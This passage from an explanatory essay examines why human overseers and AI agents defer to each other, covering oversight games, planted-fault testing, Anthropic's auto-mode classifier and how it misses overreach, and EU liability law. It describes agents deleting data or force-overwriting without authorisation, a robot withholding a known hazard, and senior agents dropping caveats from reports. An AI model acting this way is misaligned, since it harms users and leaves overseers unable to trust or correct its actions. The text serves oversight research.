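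The overseer and the AI would both skip the check on rare occasions even if neither held a false belief. If each checks at random about 86 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing its habits, and by chance both skip the check on about 2 per cent of plans. Chance does not explain why a pair would regularly skip it.

Overseers may skip checks because they don't care about the whole loss. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it arises when effort is burdensome and others can't observe it well. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises Bengt Holmström's 1982 analysis of teams, in which members who receive only a share of the joint result tend to put in too little effort. If the engineer would bear only a fifth of the loss from a deleted backup, checking is worth 3.2 to her even when she knows that nobody else has looked. With these figures, anyone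 who bears less than about 31 per cent of the loss will skip the check without being mistaken about anything, so telling them that the AI hasn't checked wouldn't change their decision.

In another model, from Tong's (2026) *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a plan goes unchecked even though the AI and the human want the same result. The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which an AI chooses whether to act or ask and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human trusts, the plan runs exactly as it would have if the AI had never asked. Tong adds that the AI may know something about the plan that the human can't see.

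In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such a grasp is hazardous. A safe one is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840:

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

Since the result is positive, the operator would let the robot proceed if it asked, as long as she didn't treat the request as evidence of a hazard. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the grasp is hazardous. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. The operator and the robot are both right, she about the general risk and it about how she would respond, but the arrangement fails because a request gives her no information.

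Tong also shows that the human can learn over repeated rounds not to trust the robot too much, if she sees the results. In the warehouse, nine in ten hazardous grasps would drop something or topple the stack, so the operator would soon trust the robot less. The engineer would have seen no such failure for months. Unlike the robot, her agent did not know about the danger, and it asked for approval because its instructions told it to.

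All these games treat the AI as a player that weighs consequences and predicts the human's behaviour, but current agents may defer out of habit learned in training. In Google DeepMind's tests, agents that followed bad advice mostly accepted it as fact and seldom cited the user's authority. Training that rewards agreement could produce this behaviour without the agent estimating how carefully the user had checked. The Bayes' rule calculations hold either way, because they depend on how often the reviewer approves faulty plans, not on why the AI defers. The checking game is a less certain guide to how the AI treats human approval.

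An AI that defers to its overseer out of habit should respond differently to news about the overseer than one that defers strategically. Suppose someone tells an AI that its overseer catches only 13.6 per cent of faults. With the figures above, a check of its own is then worth 16 × 0.864, or about 13.8, against a cost of 5, so a strategic AI would start to check. One that deferred out of habit might repeat the figure correctly and keep deferring, just as some agents in CAVE-BENCH cited the evidence for a piece of work and then undid the work.

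## Ways to restore an independent check

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), designers have mostly tried to reduce people's reliance on AI in two ways. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, while others explain how the AI works or how certain it is. An explanation can help, but it comes from the system whose plan is in doubt, so a person who accepts it without checking is still relying on the AI. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it by making the answer easy to verify.

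A remedy can break a mutual deference loop only if it produces an independent check. Getting the engineer in the backup case to ask her colleague about the backup would have produced one, whereas telling her how confident the agent was would not have.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some systems make overseers record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that their first decision can't simply copy it, and then ask them to settle any difference. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of judges who enter their reasoning before they see a defendant's risk score.

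Psychologists call designs of this kind cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with explaining the AI's recommendations. But the better people performed with a system, the less they tended to trust and like it. That could limit the method in workplaces, where people can often switch off what annoys them, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may already be the least likely to skip a check.

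A newer experiment suggests why starting with one's own view might help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people used a language model to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had planted plausible misinformation in the model's answers. People who over-relied on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs without first understanding the task, and they sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. The study observed these habits without assigning them, so it can't show whether hasty people would become careful if a system made them start with the task.

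Deciding first doesn't guarantee people will stick to their decision, though. Some pathologists in Rosbach's study and many players in Klingbeil's cooperation game gave up their own judgement once they saw the AI's.

This method needs some adjustment for agents, because the overseer may have no plan of her own to compare with the agent's. She could still write down what must survive the work, and where it is, before she reads the proposal. The engineer would have written "customer backup" and then realized she didn't know where it was, which would have given her a reason to ask her colleague. A vaguer commitment may achieve less. In Yan's experiment, people who had decided in advance that the assistant must ask them about certain actions still approved most of the oversteps it asked about.

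Nobody could do this for every command. In Anthropic's sample of actions by customers' agents, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If the same share held for a developer who answers 200 requests a day, she would face one or two such actions daily and could spend five minutes thinking through each.

The main objection is that the AI's judgement is sometimes better than the person's. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it, and the organisation then loses the benefit of the AI's good advice. This matters less in the backup example, where the engineer would have contributed a fact that the agent didn't have.

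### Planting known faults

Airport staff who screen baggage rarely see a real weapon, so software adds false images of weapons to some of their X-rays and then tells them whether they spotted each one. An organisation could similarly plant dangerous commands among an agent's requests, as Anthropic did once per session with its testers. It could do this routinely, block the commands from running, and tell the reviewer straight away when she had approved one.

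Planting faults in the agent's work would help stop an overseer's missed faults from increasing her trust in the agent, because she would learn about each planted fault within seconds instead of months later.

The organisation would also learn its reviewers' catch rate, which it needs to work out how much evidence an approval provides. A reliable estimate takes many plants. If a reviewer stops 3 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true rate is about 3 to 38 per cent. If she stops 14 out of 100, it is about 8 to 22 per cent. At one plant in every 50 requests, someone who answers 200 requests a day would take 25 working days to see 100 plants. A team could get an estimate sooner by pooling its results, though the average might hide one very careless member.

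It's less clear that planting would keep people alert when they supervise agents. Yan's participants regularly found something to refuse, which may be why they did better than Anthropic's testers, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Whether planted faults provide an independent check depends on which faults are chosen. A command that obviously wipes a disk tests only whether the reviewer reads the request. She could catch every plant of that kind and still approve the deletion of old_2024, because nothing in that request looked wrong. A better plant would be a request to delete a folder with a dull name and important contents, which she could catch only by opening the folder or asking someone. Such faults take longer to prepare and to check for. If the organisation uses only obvious faults, it will train reviewers to spot plants, then report a high catch rate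 that doesn't apply to the mistakes it fears most.

### Stating what nobody has checked

An agent could also separate what it has verified from what it has assumed. Its request about old_2024 might have read: "I checked the folder's size and when someone last opened it. I have not looked inside or searched for another copy. Where does the company keep its customer backup?" The engineer could not have answered the last question by trusting the agent or clicking "yes".

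This helps only if people read such statements and act on them, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a 2026 randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". In Skitka's flight simulator, adding "Verify" to every message had no significant effect. But both warnings were general, and people learn nothing new from rereading "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Statements such as "I have not searched for another copy" may work better because they describe a specific gap in the plan, though people could well start skipping these too after seeing a hundred of them. Keeping the statements short and saving the open questions for steps that are hard to undo would at least slow that down.

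The list of things the agent has verified is risky because it gives the overseer a reason to stop looking, and it may be wrong. If the agent found a folder called "backup_copy" and didn't open it, it might report that a second copy exists. The software around the agent could reduce this risk by showing the command the agent ran and its result alongside each claim, so the overseer can see the evidence.

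In a multi-agent system, a caveat may also disappear before it reaches a person. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the chair of a British parliamentary committee and write reports from real written evidence. The researchers rewrote one claim from each of two witnesses so that it carried two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. Depending on the model, the reports left out both limitations in 20 to 65 per cent of the claims they cited. Reminding the models of the chair's duties lowered the overall rate from 47 to 33 per cent. The three people who labelled a sample of the reports disagreed widely about when a limitation had been lost, so these rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often limitations are lost. Still, an overseer who reads only a senior agent's summary might never learn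 that nobody had searched for a second copy.

### A checker that doesn't read the agent's reasons

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions. This model is the classifier that stopped far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but the software first removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

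Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any step, for example that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. A reviewer may accept that reason instead of judging the action. Anthropic removes the tool results mainly because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages.

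Leaving this material in made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Taking out the user's messages as well made it miss the fewest of these actions, but it then blocked things users had clearly asked for. A drawback of the chosen design is that when an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a database or made it up.

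The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about anything the first flags. Anthropic measured each stage's errors on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, real cases of overreach, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
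|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch nearly all 5, but it would also block about 85 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about 4 dangerous actions and block about 4 harmless ones. Few people would put up with the first stage alone, so Anthropic accepts more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

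The 17 per cent is nine missed actions out of 52, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The figure therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared history, but treated a weak sign of consent as permission. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as approval for a forced overwrite that the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls such signs "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewording the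 classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

The classifier was supposed to check the AI, but it relied on human approval in the same way the AI does. It had evidence of danger but gave more weight to a person's apparent approval, although the person may never have considered the action.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind might not have saved the backup. It mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and the engineer had authorised the deletion of old_2024 by name. Without the results of the agent's searches, it also could not have determined what was in the folder. Its independent check on permission would have helped in several of the accidents where agents acted without asking. To check that the plan is sound, a person or another program has to look at the disk.

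### AI checkers that accept other people's reports

A checker with access to the facts can still rely on someone else's account of them. *Trusting the Tool* tested this by asking language models to audit functions in C and C++, programming languages in which small oversights often create security holes. Each function came with notes in the style of an automated scanner. Some notes falsely claimed that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. A model could catch either error by reading the function.

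False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model detected 75 per cent of vulnerable functions when given true notes about certain operations, but 64 per cent when given a false assurance about the same operations. Four of seven models tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

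The DeepSeek model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. It was usually able to refute both. When the researchers had it verify each claim as a separate task, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. Most of the difference therefore came from whether it looked. (Proving that a check is absent is also somewhat harder than finding one that exists, so ability may explain part of it.)

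An agent's list of what it has verified is a set of assurances, and an overseer's approval acts as another. If other AI checkers treat these assurances as these auditors treated the scanner's notes, they will search more often after reading "I have not looked for a second copy" than after reading "a second copy exists".

Telling the models to be more sceptical didn't reliably help. Rewriting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on functions with false assurances by 18 points in the first test, but by only 7 on a new set, where the gain could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note had no effect. The most successful method verified each claim in a separate step, then showed the auditor which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent.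 A second model's improvement, from 78 to 84 per cent, was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls to the model.

The researchers also had the model audit each function before seeing the notes, much as Buçinca and colleagues delayed showing people the AI's answer. This made true notes slightly more useful but gave little protection against false assurances; like the pathologists, the model could form its own view and then abandon it.

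Organisations may instead add a senior agent to review what other agents report. Xie and colleagues tested such agents with real papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One agent read a paper and its reviews and recommended a decision. The senior agent, which had the same documents, then made the final decision. In the hardest version, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it.

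Across all eight models, the final decision followed the vague majority in 48 per cent of cases. The figure was 20 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 71 per cent with GLM-5.3. Conferences make mistakes, so some of these decisions may have been right. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference 31 per cent of the time, so the reviews seem to account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points.

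The second agent's decision matched the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, and in 891 of 939 even when it had instructions to override recommendations that merely counted votes. An organisation paying for both levels of review would have got nearly the same decisions from the first alone. This agreement doesn't prove that the second agent failed to think, since both had read the same documents.

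Those instructions lowered the share of decisions that followed the vague majority from 48 to 28 per cent. They also lowered the agents' agreement with a majority that had argued its case in detail, from 99 to 91 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to agree.

The models did much better when they could compare a specific claim with a record. In another test, they played a judge in real US Supreme Court cases, and the researchers inserted a false statement about each case's history into one lawyer's argument. Only 2.9 per cent of 3,832 rulings repeated it as fact. The models may have remembered some of these cases from training, so this doesn't prove that they consulted the record. They also openly corrected the mistake in only 9 per cent of rulings, or 25 per cent when reminded of their duties.

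An AI checker may be more useful when asked a narrow factual question than when asked for a general review of a plan. A checker told to "find another copy of these files and give its location" has less opportunity to defer to someone else's judgment than one asked "Is this deletion safe?", and a person can confirm its answer by opening that location.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

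High-risk systems include those used in areas such as education and asylum, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that tidies a company's file server would probably not count. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

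Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether a law should require awareness of automation bias rather than a reduction in it. They see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice that the bias exists. People can believe such a notice and still approve a plan they haven't examined. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. All of them followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe one, even though they had already seen it malfunction.

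The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, which has less influence over the problem than the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The deployer decides how many cases overseers handle and what managers hold them accountable for, and it influences how tired they get. Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent overseers and give them training and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a duty to address the bias into the article.

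Enforcement would be hard either way, because a single bad approval rarely proves bias. The overseer may have checked the plan and misjudged it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine overseers' working conditions and the time stamps on their decisions. An approval given two seconds after a long plan appeared would suggest that the overseer had not read it. Planted faults could provide better evidence, since they produce many decisions with known right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that European lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper step, they want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias, so that providers have to keep up with it.

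Another provision could weaken the practice of deciding first. Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. A provider could therefore claim exemption from the oversight duties because a person decides first, even if she routinely changes her decision to match the AI's.

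European data-protection law offers a stricter test. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score. If it did, the law could treat the decision as automated, even though a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. By that standard, the engineer's signature would count for little, because she based her decision entirely on the agent's proposal.

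Htin would rely more on the law of negligence. Under the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

If one in every 400 checks of an agent's deletions prevents a loss, an organisation that skips the checks would be negligent when each check costs less than a 400th of that loss. This formula is harder to apply when an AI detects patterns that people can't see, because a doctor couldn't verify them however hard she tried. In such cases, Htin would require the developer to show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Otherwise the overseer may become what Htin calls a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing.

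Laux (2023) developed a broader approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* while the Act was still a draft. He starts from an argument in democratic theory that people can trust democratic government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers build in some distrust of officials, who may fail or abuse their power. Laux would design AI oversight the same way, assuming that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives.

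Most importantly for the loop, he wants organisations to justify their use of human oversight with evidence that it works. They would test their overseers' performance and publish the results, especially in the public sector. An organisation that had to publish a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would find it hard to present its overseers as a safeguard.

Laux also proposes people who review the overseers' work after the fact, a right to appeal, and some rotation of outside auditors, who might otherwise go easy on a company to win its next contract. Rotation makes auditors harder for a company to influence but gives them less time to learn how a system works.

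Laux is cautious about adding a second overseer. The draft Act required at least two people to confirm the results of remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but did not explain why two would be better than one. A second person might make corruption harder, but Laux argues that improving the judgement itself would usually take at least three people, because with only two, one person's mistake can't be outvoted. Even three would add little if each told the next what to expect, as the nurses who double-checked medicines nearly always did.

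Any test of overseers also needs an agreed right answer. Laux expects agreement to be difficult when overseers are supposed to protect fairness, because people disagree about which decisions are fair. Agreement should be easier for safety, and easier still for a planted version of the backup case, where the tester knows what is in the folder and whether another copy exists.
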